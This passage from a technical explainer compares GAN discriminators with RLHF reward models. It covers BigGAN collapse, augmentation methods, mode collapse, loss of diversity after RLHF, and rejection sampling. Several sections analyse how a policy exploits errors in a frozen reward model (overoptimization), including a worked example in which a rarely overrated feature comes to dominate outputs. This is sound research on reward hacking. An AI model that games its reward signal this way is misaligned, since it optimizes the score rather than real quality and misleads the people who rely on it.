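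This happened with every regularization method they used. BigGAN's discriminator already had spectral normalization, so a slope limit evidently doesn't stop a network from memorizing more than a million photographs. Photographs are far apart in pixel space, so a score can change slowly and still be high at each one and lower in between. The generator didn't appear to have memorized anything, since the training photographs closest to its images looked clearly different from them.

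### The price of stability

Brock and colleagues could prevent the collapse with $R_1$, which penalizes the discriminator's slope at real photographs, but the images got much worse. At the default strength of 10, training was stable but the Inception Score fell by 45%. The weakest penalty that still prevented sudden collapse had a strength of 1, and it lowered the score by 20%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and other penalties on the discriminator had a similar tradeoff. Brock and colleagues concluded that it was better to accept that training would eventually collapse and to stop it before then.

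The BigGAN paper also suggests how memorization could destabilize the discriminator. BigGAN's loss gives no gradient for a photograph that the discriminator already classifies correctly and confidently. Once the discriminator has memorized nearly all the photographs, its updates come almost entirely from generated images, and those updates only push its scores down. Eventually it misclassifies many real photographs as generated, which triggers a large correction. This would explain the sudden spikes in the discriminator's weights, but remedies based on this explanation didn't work. Changing the loss so that more photographs kept contributing to it did not prevent collapse, and a smaller discriminator made training worse.

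Training on far more data seemed to make BigGAN more stable. Brock and colleagues also trained it on 292 million images from JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset, and those runs stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps. At 2,048 images per step, 500,000 steps make about three and a half passes through those images, while BigGAN's 165,000 steps on ImageNet make more than 250 passes through that dataset, so the discriminator had much less opportunity to memorize JFT-300M. But the JFT-300M images are also more varied and complex, so the comparison doesn't show that reduced memorization caused the stability.

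### What happens when the discriminator is frozen

In another experiment, Brock and colleagues resumed training from 10,000 or 20,000 steps before a collapse and froze either the generator or the discriminator. When they froze the generator, the discriminator stayed stable and its loss slowly approached zero. When they froze the discriminator, the generator collapsed immediately and the discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, rose above 300.

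Under BigGAN's loss, a generated image with raw score $s$ contributes $\max(0, 1+s)$. Freezing the discriminator also fixes its loss on the training photographs, so nearly all of the increase in loss must have come from generated images. Their average score must have been around 300, when a score of 1 already counts as confidently real. Spectral normalization didn't prevent this, and even a strict limit on the discriminator's slope can allow such large scores. A 128×128 color image has 49,152 values between −1 and 1, so two images can be up to 443 units apart, and a discriminator with a slope of at most 1 can give them scores that differ by 443.

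This experiment is the most direct evidence from large GANs about frozen critics. Until its updates stopped, the same discriminator had been training a record-setting generator. The generator had no KL penalty and could follow the discriminator's gradient, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly an RLHF policy would exploit a frozen reward model. Lowering the discriminator's learning rate but not the generator's also caused immediate collapse. Giving the discriminator extra steps either made no difference or delayed collapse while severely impairing training.

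### How a memorizing critic can train a good generator

Brock and colleagues considered memorization consistent with the discriminator's role, which they saw as distilling the training data and giving the generator a useful signal, not necessarily generalizing. *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, asked why a discriminator that had memorized its training data would score about 50% on the validation set. That set contains only real photographs, so a discriminator that labeled every image outside its training set as generated would score 0%. One commenter replied that a coin flip would give 50%. The poster agreed but still found the result odd, and tentatively concluded that the network's output is nonsensical on images unlike those it trained on, so it labels about half of them real.

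Experiments with smaller datasets suggest another explanation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, trained BigGAN on 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10. The discriminator's training accuracy rose to nearly 100% while its validation accuracy fell below 30%, which is worse than guessing. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, saw a similar change when they trained StyleGAN2 on faces. As the discriminator overfit, its raw scores for validation photographs moved closer to its scores for generated images. Memorization may therefore eventually lead to the 0% that the LessWrong author expected, and BigGAN's discriminators on ImageNet may have gone only part of the way there.

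BigGAN's discriminators may still have been able to distinguish unseen photographs from generated images, even with an accuracy of 50% on the unseen photographs. That depends on how often they classified generated images as real. If they did so 2% of the time, which would fit a loss near zero, they would have classified unseen photographs as real 25 times as often as generated images. They would then have learned a good deal about the current generator's flaws.

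Training the generator depends on the discriminator's ability to detect those flaws. The generator's update uses the discriminator's gradient at generated images, and the discriminator has just trained on images like them. The discriminator's outputs on unseen photographs don't enter the update. They matter only if the generator produces images that resemble unseen photographs and the discriminator wrongly pushes it away from them.

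Gwern offered a more speculative account in the comments on the LessWrong post. In it, the discriminator learns a fuzzy region around each training photograph and pushes the generator out of it, and these regions shrink as training continues. The generator could be certain of winning only if it copied the photographs. Because neural networks favor simple functions, it learns a general model of images first and never reaches the point of copying. This would explain why BigGAN's generator didn't memorize, but Gwern called the account hand-waving and pointed out that memorization seemed unlikely in the JFT-300M runs.

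Memorization eventually becomes harmful. Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces. In every run, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, where lower is better) fell in the same way at first and then rose, and it rose sooner with fewer photographs. The rise began when the discriminator's scores for real and generated images no longer overlapped enough. By then its gradient depended on only a few features, so the generator could produce nonsense in every other respect. A discriminator can therefore be useful without recognizing new photographs, but only while its gradient contains enough detail about the generator's errors.

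### Altering every image the discriminator sees

Developers of image classifiers reduce overfitting with data augmentation, training on randomly shifted, rotated or recolored copies of each photograph. Augmentation needs more care in a GAN because a generator trained to match altered photographs will also draw the alterations, a problem researchers call leaking. Zhao and colleagues tested several ways of applying random shifts, color changes and blanked-out squares while training a BigGAN on all of CIFAR-10.

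| Images altered | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 9.59 |
| Real images only | 49.38 |
| Real and generated images, but only in the discriminator's updates | 126.96 |
| Real and generated images, in both networks' updates | 8.59 |

In the second row, the alterations leaked into the generated images, which had the same odd colors and missing squares. The third row is worse because the generator was trained on the discriminator's outputs for unaltered images. The discriminator recognized fewer than 10% of the unaltered generated images as generated, although it classified altered images with over 90% accuracy. Arjovsky and Bottou had warned of this problem when noise is added only in the discriminator's updates. The last row is DiffAugment, the method that Zhao and colleagues recommend. Its alterations have to be differentiable so that the gradient can pass back through them to the generator.

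Why don't the alterations leak when both networks see them? Karras and colleagues give a condition. The generator can recover the original distribution if no other distribution would look the same after alteration. Suppose that all the real photographs are upright and that, with probability $p$, the training code turns an image to one of four orientations at random, including upright. If a share $a$ of the generated images are upright beforehand, the share afterwards is

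$$(1-p)\,a + \frac{p}{4}$$

At $p = 1$ this is one quarter whatever $a$ is, so the discriminator can't detect whether the generator draws people upside down. For any smaller $p$, the shares match the real ones only if $a = 1$. With $p = 0.8$, for example, 40% of the altered real photographs are upright and 20% have each of the other orientations. In practice, rotations can still leak into the generated images when $p$ is close to 1, but Karras and colleagues found that leaks were unlikely below about 0.8.

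Their full method, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), also adjusts $p$ during training according to how badly the discriminator is overfitting. One measure they tested compares the discriminator's average raw scores, written $\bar s$, on training, validation and generated images:

$$\frac{\bar s_{\text{train}} - \bar s_{\text{val}}}{\bar s_{\text{train}} - \bar s_{\text{gen}}}$$

This measure is 0 when validation photographs score like training photographs and 1 when they score like generated images. Karras and colleagues normally used a simpler measure that doesn't require setting photographs aside for validation. It is the share of training photographs with positive scores minus the share with negative scores. Every four batches, the algorithm raises $p$ slightly if this simpler measure is above 0.6, which corresponds to 80% positive scores, and lowers it otherwise.

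Both methods help most when there are few training photographs. Zhao and colleagues compared them on FFHQ at 256×256 pixels, and the table gives the FID for each.

| Training photographs | StyleGAN2 | With ADA | With DiffAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 6.16 | 5.46 | 5.05 |
| 10,000 | 14.75 | 8.13 | 7.86 |
| 5,000 | 26.60 | 10.96 | 10.45 |
| 1,000 | 62.16 | 21.29 | 25.66 |

ADA lowered the FID from 57.26 to 18.22 on 1,336 faces from works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Karras and colleagues also improved the CIFAR-10 record from 5.59 to 2.42, although ADA alone reached 3.49 and the rest came from tuning the model for that dataset. Every kind of augmentation they tested at a fixed strength made the results worse when they used all of FFHQ plus mirror images (140,000 images). *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, warns that severe overfitting can persist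 even with adaptive augmentation when there are fewer than 100 images.

Other ways of weakening the discriminator worked less well. On 10% of CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues lowered StyleGAN2's FID from 34.05 to 26.87 by making the $R_1$ penalty 10,000 times stronger, but DiffAugment reached 14.50 with the original penalty. Results on smaller discriminators conflict. Karras and colleagues found that shrinking StyleGAN2's discriminator didn't prevent overfitting and usually did harm, while Zhao and colleagues reduced overfitting by shrinking both of BigGAN's networks. *Deceive D* (2021) instead labels some generated images as real to make the discriminator less confident.

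### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent large GANs still use augmentation, but with plenty of data it makes little difference. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, trained a generator on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels with a penalty that keeps each output close to its input noise. Augmenting the discriminator's images lowered the FID from 3.98 to 3.86, and from 2.54 to 2.38 when a classifier also guided the generator's training. *Adversarial Semantic Augmentation for Training Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data* (2025) continues the work on small datasets by altering the features a network computes from an image instead of the image itself.

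In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) enlarged the generator and discriminator separately and found that both changes helped, but enlarging the discriminator helped more. If memorization were the main obstacle at large scale, a larger discriminator should have made the results worse, since it can memorize more. However, these runs made only about 20 passes through ImageNet, which left less time for memorization than BigGAN had. They also trained the discriminator to produce features similar to those of DINOv2, a frozen pretrained vision model. This improved the generated images considerably, even though the generator had no direct contact with DINOv2. Their largest model reached an FID of 2.18.

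A discriminator can make the FID misleadingly good if it shares features with the ImageNet-trained network that computes the score. Hyun and colleagues repeated the evaluation with features from a different network, CLIP, and their model still beat the earlier GAN StyleGAN-XL, scoring 1.86 against 2.62 (lower is better). Both evaluations measure the generator's images, so they don't establish whether the larger discriminator recognized new photographs any better. They do suggest that good features help a discriminator more than limiting its size does. Reward models already have this advantage, because they usually start as copies of a pretrained language model.

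### What held-out accuracy means for a reward model

A reward model that was right on only half of held-out comparisons would be useless, because every response it scores during policy training is new to it. BigGAN's discriminators could work despite such accuracy on new photographs because their task was to judge generated images, and they received new, correctly labeled examples of those at every step. If the generator exploited an error, the discriminator's next updates could correct it, but a frozen reward model gets no further updates.

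A discriminator can also be frozen after memorizing its training data. *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) studies discriminators that steer a finished diffusion model as it generates images. Like a reward model, the discriminator scores new outputs without further training. In tests on CIFAR-10 with between 500 and 50,000 training images, it overfitted, which made the steering less effective.

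Memorization may also take a different form in a reward model. A discriminator is trained on the same photographs repeatedly, but the generated images are always new, so it can memorize only one of its two classes. In a reward model's training data, both responses in each comparison are fixed. The model could memorize which response won each comparison and learn nothing that applies to other responses. Testing it on held-out comparisons would reveal this, so the test is necessary for a reward model in a way that it isn't for a discriminator.

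A reward model that passes the test may still fail under optimization. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's responses has a strange feature, the reward model overrates those responses by one point, and all other responses have equal scores. A held-out set of 5,000 comparisons would contain about one such response, so the error would change the measured accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, optimization multiplies the odds of the strange responses by $\exp(1/0.1)$, or about 22,000, and the best policy produces them 69% of the time. A frozen discriminator with high accuracy on new photographs wouldn't be safe either, since even the exact discriminator in the three-output example led a lightly penalized generator away from the data.

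If developers used augmentation to harden a reward model, they would lose the guarantee against leaking, which relies on a generator matching a real distribution. A policy trained on preferences has no such distribution to match. The failed third row of Zhao and colleagues' test still suggests that a critic should train on the same kind of input it will later score. Developers who train a reward model on altered text but use it to score unaltered responses risk a similar mismatch.

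Training a critic to ignore alterations also carries a risk. Karras and colleagues tested an earlier method, balanced consistency regularization, which trains the discriminator to give an image and its altered copy the same score. When the alterations were small shifts, the generator began to produce shifted faces, because nothing penalized it for them. A reward model trained to ignore spelling mistakes would likewise give a policy no reason to avoid them. This kind of training is safe only for changes that people don't care about.

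## Experiments on lost variety in GANs and in language models tuned with RLHF

A generator can fail by making too few kinds of image, even if every image is convincing. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the statistical term for a peak in a distribution. Language models also lose variety when developers tune them. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* cites the well-known complaint that ChatGPT can't seem to produce more than a handful of jokes. In the experiments, these similar-looking losses had mostly different causes.

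### A generator that never settles

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a small GAN on points in a plane. The real points formed eight tight clusters, each with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, evenly spaced around a ring. The standard GAN never learned the whole ring. At any moment nearly all its points lay on a single cluster, and the cluster kept changing:

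1. The discriminator scores one part of the ring higher than the rest, so the generator moves its points there.
2. Most points in that cluster are now generated ones, so the discriminator's next updates lower its score for the cluster, even though real points lie there too.
3. The other clusters now contain only real points, and their scores rise.
4. The generator moves its points to one of them, and the cycle starts again.

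Arora and colleagues used a three-point example to predict this kind of chase for players that jump straight to their best responses, and Metz and colleagues found it with ordinary gradient steps. The generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is a delta function, a distribution with all its probability on the highest-scoring point, so Metz and colleagues describe each generator update as "a partial collapse towards a delta function".

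Their remedy, unrolling, lets the generator's update take account of how the discriminator will respond. Before each generator update, the algorithm simulates $K$ discriminator updates and measures the generator's loss against the simulated discriminator. It then computes the gradient back through those simulated updates:

$$\frac{d f_K}{d\theta_G} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_G} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

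Here $f$ is the GAN objective, $\theta_G$ the generator's weights and $\theta_D^K$ the discriminator's weights after the simulated updates. The first term treats the discriminator as fixed, as ordinary GAN training does. The second accounts for how the discriminator's weights would change if the generator changed, so it discourages changes that the discriminator would quickly learn to reject. Simply training the discriminator for $K$ extra steps gives only the first term.

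With ten simulated steps, the generator soon covered all eight clusters. Metz and colleagues also used a version of StackedMNIST, where each image contains three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, ten steps of unrolling raised the number of combinations the generator produced from 31 to 327. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the number rose from 628 to 817. Larger models covered all 1,000 without unrolling. Unrolling also increases the computation per training step in proportion to the number of simulated steps, $K$.

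Lost variety can be hard to see. On CIFAR-10, images from GANs with and without unrolling looked equally good and equally varied. Metz and colleagues therefore took photographs from the training set and, for each one, searched for the noise vector that brought each generator closest to reproducing it. The generators trained with ten simulated steps gave the best match for 61% of the photographs, and the standard ones for less than 1%.

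Unrolling would change nothing in RLHF with a frozen reward model. The reward model's weights don't change with the policy, so the second term is zero.

### Showing the discriminator several images at once

A discriminator that receives one image at a time has to detect repetition indirectly, by learning that some kinds of image have become too common. In *PacGAN*, Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) instead give it $m$ images together, either all real or all generated, and train it to label the whole group. This method, which they call packing, requires enlarging only the discriminator's input layer. The loss and the generator stay the same.

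To see why packing helps, suppose that the ten digits are equally common in the real data. One generator never draws a 3 or an 8 and draws the other eight digits equally often. Another draws five digits too often, at 14% each, and the other five too rarely, at 6% each. Both generators misplace 20% of their probability. Over pairs of digits, the first generator misplaces 36%, because 36% of real pairs contain a 3 or an 8 and it never produces those pairs. The second misplaces only 24%. A discriminator that sees pairs therefore has more evidence against the generator with missing digits, so training puts more pressure on that generator.

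On the ring of eight clusters, packing two points together raised the average number of clusters covered from 6.3 to 7.9. The standard GAN did much better here than in the experiment by Metz and colleagues, so the severity of collapse depends heavily on the setup. Lin and colleagues also compared packing with minibatch discrimination, an older method that adds a layer near the discriminator's output to compare the images in a training batch. The table shows how many of the 1,000 StackedMNIST combinations each method produced.

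| Networks | Standard GAN | Minibatch discrimination | Two images packed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger networks | 79 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Small, discriminator half the generator's size | 488 | 837 | 841 |
| Small, discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | 79 | 264 | 485 |

The larger networks trained with two generator updates for every discriminator update, which may have encouraged collapse. Minibatch discrimination was unstable in these networks. Lin and colleagues suspect this was because it increased the discriminator to 48 million parameters, compared with 4.3 million with packing. The parameters that packing adds don't explain its advantage, since discriminator size had little effect when the researchers varied it separately on a grid of 25 clusters.

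Packing also helped a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty. A small version covered 314 combinations without packing and 928 with samples packed in pairs. This suggests that in practice, the critic stays too far from its optimum for the guarantee claimed in "Wasserstein GAN" to hold.

### Estimating variety from duplicates

StackedMNIST has a known number of varieties, but nobody knows how many different faces a generator ought to produce. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many a generator does produce from how soon it repeats itself. Their test relies on the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. It has four steps:

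1. Generate a batch of $s$ images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to pick out the 20 closest pairs.
3. Have a person check whether any of these pairs are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches to estimate how often duplicates occur.

If a generator produces $N$ different images equally often, the chance of at least one duplicate is about

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{s^2}{2N}\right)$$

Batches of about 400 faces from a standard GAN trained on CelebA contained a duplicate at least half the time. A duplicate probability of one half gives $N = 400^2/(2\log 2)$, or about 115,000 distinct faces. Arora and Zhang's simpler estimate, $s^2$, gives 160,000. At 640 images, 90% of batches contained duplicates, which implies about 89,000 faces, so the two measurements roughly agree. All three estimates are below the 200,000 or so photographs in the training set. The duplicated faces didn't closely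 match any training photograph, so the generator hadn't simply memorized a subset.

The test can mislead if a generator strongly favors a few images. If one image makes up 10% of the output, a batch of 20 will contain it at least twice 61% of the time, even if the other 90% is highly varied. But producing one image that often would also be a failure. An imperfect similarity measure can only miss duplicates, so a better one would lower the estimate of variety.

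On CIFAR-10, Arora and Zhang tested the GAN with the best Inception Score they knew of. A batch of 50 generated frogs had an even chance of containing a duplicate, which implies that the GAN could produce only about 1,800 different frogs, while the dataset has 6,000 photographs of them. A GAN can therefore score well on image quality and still produce little variety. They also trained face GANs with discriminators of different sizes. Variety grew almost in proportion to discriminator size, as Arora and colleagues had suggested on theoretical grounds, and then leveled off. Arora and Zhang call this a crude first test, and suggest that making the discriminator larger may help further only if other settings, such as the number of layers, change too.

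### Variety before and after RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models after supervised fine-tuning with the same models after RLHF. They tested the models on summarizing Reddit posts and following instructions. For each of 500 prompts, they sampled 16 responses at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

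They measured variety in three ways. The first counts distinct sequences of up to five words or word pieces, with a correction for length. The second converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning and computes the average distance between the vectors. The third uses a language model to check how often sentences from different responses contradict or imply one another, and treats more contradictions and fewer implications as more variety.

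Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF substantially reduced the variety of responses to the same prompt. They also measured variety across prompts, using one response to each of the 500. RLHF reduced this too, but by less and only on some measures. The models apparently wrote more uniformly whatever the subject.

Variety fell while measured quality was still rising. With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF models beat the supervised ones, both on prompts like those in training and on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, such as news articles for the summarization model. Kirk and colleagues had set the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.05$ partly to avoid overoptimization.

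### Losses before the reward model

Comparing RLHF with supervised fine-tuning misses any variety the supervised stage had already removed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two lines of tuned models with the base model on 15 tasks. On average, the supervised stage alone removed 62% of the base model's variety in the line that learned to write out its reasoning, and 38% in the other. The paper attributes the larger loss to demonstrations that were too similar because they came from only two teacher models.

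Later stages had less variety left to remove in the line that had already lost more. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, mainly reduced variety in the other line. A final stage of reinforcement learning restored about 5% of the variety the first line had lost and reduced variety further in the second. So the same algorithm can raise or lower variety depending on the model it starts from.

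Some of this loss may be harmless. The paper reports an almost total collapse on school mathematics, where 16 samples had little more variety of meaning than one, but correct solutions to an easy problem tend to resemble each other. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found clearer harm on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. It compared two models, one of which had trained on its demonstrations for much longer. That model solved slightly more problems on the first attempt (15.8% against 15.2%), but fewer when both models had several attempts (27.0% against 30.5%), because its attempts were too similar.

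### How small preferences become near-certainties

The KL-penalized objective can remove variety even when the reward model is right. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) analyzes a prompt with two acceptable outputs. Suppose that 60% of labelers prefer output A and 40% prefer B, and that the starting model gives each half the time. An accurate Bradley-Terry reward model scores A higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$. The best policy multiplies the odds by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the odds of A become

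$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$ the policy gives A 60% of the time, matching the labelers' split. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives A 98.3% of the time, and at the value that Kirk and colleagues used, 99.97%. According to the paper, developers usually choose $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. A 60% preference therefore becomes a nearly fixed answer, even though the reward model has no error for the policy to exploit.

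*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise observes that variety can collapse despite the penalty, depending on $\beta$. Removing the penalty makes the collapse worse. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) studies a simplified problem in which the policy chooses from a fixed set of outputs, and proves that two standard reinforcement learning algorithms collapse the policy's variety when there is no penalty. Adding the penalty back doesn't increase variety in this analysis, so it can't be expected to restore variety lost during supervised fine-tuning.

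### Do raters prefer typical text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, put part of the blame on the human comparisons. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Raters may therefore favor typical text even when it is no better, and a perfect reward model would learn to favor it too. For any one prompt, Zhang and colleagues treat the reward for a response $y$ as

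$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha\log b(y)$$

plus a noise term. Here $u(y)$ is the response's true quality, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $b(y)$ is the base model's probability for the response, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto b(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent on $b(y)$ greater than 1, so among responses of equal true quality, the policy puts even more probability on the most typical ones than the base model does.

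To estimate the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of correctness and helpfulness. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical response tended to get a higher helpfulness rating, with $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of the estimated bias may be a reasonable preference for text that is easier to read.

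The size of the effect is also uncertain. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent on $b(y)$ is 6.7, and an answer that the base model gives twice as often as an equally good alternative becomes about 100 times as common. But Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the whole response's log-probability. This makes no difference for a one-token answer, but for a 100-token answer the same estimate gives an exponent of about 1.06. Both calculations also assume that helpfulness ratings and rewards share a scale. The data are good evidence that raters lean towards typical text, but they don't establish that this is the main cause of lost variety.

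Zhang and colleagues also found that much of the variety is still in the tuned model. Their method, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each. In creative writing, this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one response at a time. Models asked to name a US state kept giving California and Texas, but when asked for a list of states with probabilities, they gave probabilities close to how often the names occur in a collection of pretraining text.

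The written probabilities may not cause the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers and found that the method performed similarly or worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers per question, the plain request achieved 92.8% coverage on simple questions, while a version that also asked for probabilities achieved 87.2%.

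### A critic that scores one response at a time

| Cause of lost variety | Must the critic be changing? | Must the critic be wrong? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling between GAN networks | Yes | No | Unrolling, packing |
| Concentration on the highest reward | No | No | A stronger KL penalty |
| Raters' preference for typical text | No | No, it predicts the ratings correctly | Other comparisons, a stronger KL penalty |
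| Supervised fine-tuning on narrow data | There is no critic | There is no critic | More varied demonstrations, less training on them |

A GAN that collapses has failed at its objective, which is to match the data, whereas a policy that gives everyone the same joke may be doing what its objective rewards. The reward model scores each response separately, so the thousandth copy of a joke gets the same score as the first. Only the KL penalty discourages the repetition, and it does so weakly at the usual values of $\beta$.

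A list of five jokes is a single response, so a reward model can detect a repeated joke within it and score the list lower, much as a packed discriminator can detect repeated images. This may partly explain why asking for lists brings back variety, though none of these experiments tested that explanation.

Developers could apply packing to RLHF by training a reward model to score several responses to the same prompt as a group. Since the policy would draw those responses independently, it could raise the chance of a varied group only by spreading its probability over more answers. Labeling would take a lot of work, because people would have to compare whole sets of responses and decide how much variety they want. The comparisons would also need to include repetitive sets, which a varied starting model rarely produces.

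### One problem or two?

In an online discussion, the computer scientist Boaz Barak described GAN training problems and reward model overoptimization as the same kind of problem. He argued that when one model supervises another and both are learning, they can converge on outputs that nobody would consider good, and he gave overoptimization in InstructGPT as an example. He reasoned that a learned score can be accurate in general, but maximizing it leads to extreme outputs where the score no longer matches true quality.

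That argument describes exploitation well, including BigGAN's collapse against a frozen discriminator, but it explains lost variety less well. On the ring, the generator kept producing points in real clusters, and the discriminator correctly lowered its score for a cluster crowded with generated points. The reward model is also accurate in the example where the policy turns a 60% preference into 98% of its outputs. Barak had also called GAN collapse well understood, but when others objected, he explained that he meant people understood that the problem exists, not how to solve it.

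Gwern Branwen doubted that anyone had shown mode dropping to persist at scale. He asked for evidence that training like BigGAN's doesn't solve it, and that Brock was wrong to attribute it to a lack of variety within small training batches. Some results support his doubt. In Metz and colleagues' experiments, larger models covered all 1,000 combinations. Larger discriminators also gave more varied faces, and BigGAN was far more stable on JFT-300M. But the gain in face variety leveled off, and Huang and colleagues' modern network with the standard loss still missed 307 of the 1,000 combinations in StackedMNIST. His question about GANs remains open because none of the experiments that counted varieties used a model of BigGAN's size, and the Inception Score, which rose with BigGAN's batch size, ignores repetition within a category.

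Scale alone doesn't appear to have prevented the loss of variety in language models. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling added more variety in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro than in smaller models of the same families. Ordinary requests to the larger models apparently still left a lot of variety unused.

Leo Gao, first author of the overoptimization paper, replied that GAN mode collapse seemed largely unrelated to overoptimization. He pointed out that his reward models were trained only on samples from the original policy, whereas a discriminator keeps training on new samples. The measurements mostly support him. Kirk and colleagues found less variety in policies that were still improving, and supervised fine-tuning removes variety without any reward model.

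"Largely" is still the right word, because lowering $\beta$ both sharpens small preferences and magnifies the reward model's errors. Once a policy finds an error that raises its reward, it also tends to repeat it, so severe overoptimization usually reduces variety. But a developer who notices that a policy's answers are becoming more alike can't conclude that the policy is exploiting its reward model.

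## Sampling experiments: discriminator rejection sampling and best-of-n

A developer can use a frozen critic to choose among a finished generator's samples without changing the generator's weights. GAN researchers have done this with discriminator rejection sampling. Language model developers more often use best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Drawing more samples doesn't push rejection sampling past its target distribution, but best-of-n has no such target, so every extra sample shifts its output further towards whatever the critic scores highest.

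### Discriminator rejection sampling

Developers normally discard the discriminator after training. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) asked in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* whether it could still improve the generator's output. They suggest that the discriminator may hold useful information the generator hasn't learned, because generating a distribution may be harder than detecting another network's failure to do so, and because developers may stop training too early.

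Their method relies on the fact that an ideal discriminator's raw score $s(x)$ is the logarithm of the density ratio $p(x)/q(x)$. Rejection sampling is an old statistical technique for drawing from one distribution using samples from another. It needs a number $M$ at least as large as the density ratio of every output:

1. Draw an output $x$ from the generator.
2. Compute its density ratio, $\exp(s(x))$.
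3. Keep $x$ with probability $\exp(s(x))/M$, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until there are enough samples.

The chance of drawing a particular output and then keeping it is

$$q(x)\cdot\frac{p(x)}{M\,q(x)} = \frac{p(x)}{M}$$

so the kept samples follow the data distribution exactly, and the method keeps one draw in $M$ on average. In the three-output example, the density ratios are 0.57, 2 and 2, so $M = 2$. The method keeps 29% of the first output and all of the other two. That is half of all draws, and the kept samples have the correct shares (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). It can't restore an output that the generator never produces.

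Nobody can calculate $M$ for a real image GAN. Azadi and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 generated images and raised the estimate whenever a later image scored higher. The estimate was so large that 98.9% of images had less than one chance in 10,000 of being kept. They therefore added an adjustable number $\gamma$, which multiplies each image's odds of acceptance by $e^{-\gamma}$. On ImageNet, they set $\gamma$ separately for each batch so that an image at the 80th percentile had an even chance of being kept.

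When every acceptance probability is tiny, this raises them all by nearly the same factor, so their proportions barely change. But no probability can rise above 1, so the images with the highest ratios lose part of their advantage. In the three-output example, multiplying the odds by ten would mean accepting the first output 80% of the time, and it would make up 65% of the kept samples instead of the correct 40%.

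Azadi and colleagues tested the method on SAGAN, then the best published GAN for ImageNet, and on a version they had improved by training it further at a low learning rate. SAGAN's discriminator doesn't output probabilities, so they added one layer to it and trained that layer to distinguish 10,000 real images from 10,000 generated ones.

| Model | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
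|---|---|---|
| SAGAN | 52.34 | 18.21 |
| SAGAN with rejection sampling | 61.44 | 17.14 |
| Improved SAGAN | 62.36 | 14.79 |
| Improved SAGAN with rejection sampling | 76.08 | 13.57 |

The FID improved much less than the Inception Score, which ignores repetition within a category. Discriminator rejection sampling also kept some images that a pretrained classifier couldn't assign confidently to any category. Azadi and colleagues attribute this to an imperfect discriminator.

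"Discriminator Rejection Sampling" checked variety more directly on points in a plane that form a grid of 25 clusters. Rejection sampling raised the share of points close to a cluster from 70% to 90%, and the samples still covered 24.8 clusters on average. A hard threshold, which discards everything below a certain score, missed 5 of the 25 clusters when set to keep the same share of points. With a discriminator not trained to convergence, the hard threshold gave the highest share of points close to a cluster of any version, but those points came from only 4 clusters. The random acceptance step is therefore essential, because without it the method just picks high scores, as best-of-n does.

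### The Metropolis-Hastings variant

Turner, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, criticized the shift by $\gamma$ because it gives the wrong distribution even with a perfect discriminator. In their one-dimensional example, it completely missed a cluster that the generator rarely produced. Their own method needs no $M$, because it only ever compares two images:

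1. Start with a real image as the current image.
2. Draw a new image from the generator and compute its density ratio.
3. If the new ratio is at least as high as the current image's, replace the current image. If it is lower, replace it with probability equal to the new ratio divided by the current one.
4. After several hundred rounds, usually 640, output the current image. If no generated image has ever replaced the real one, start again from a generated image.

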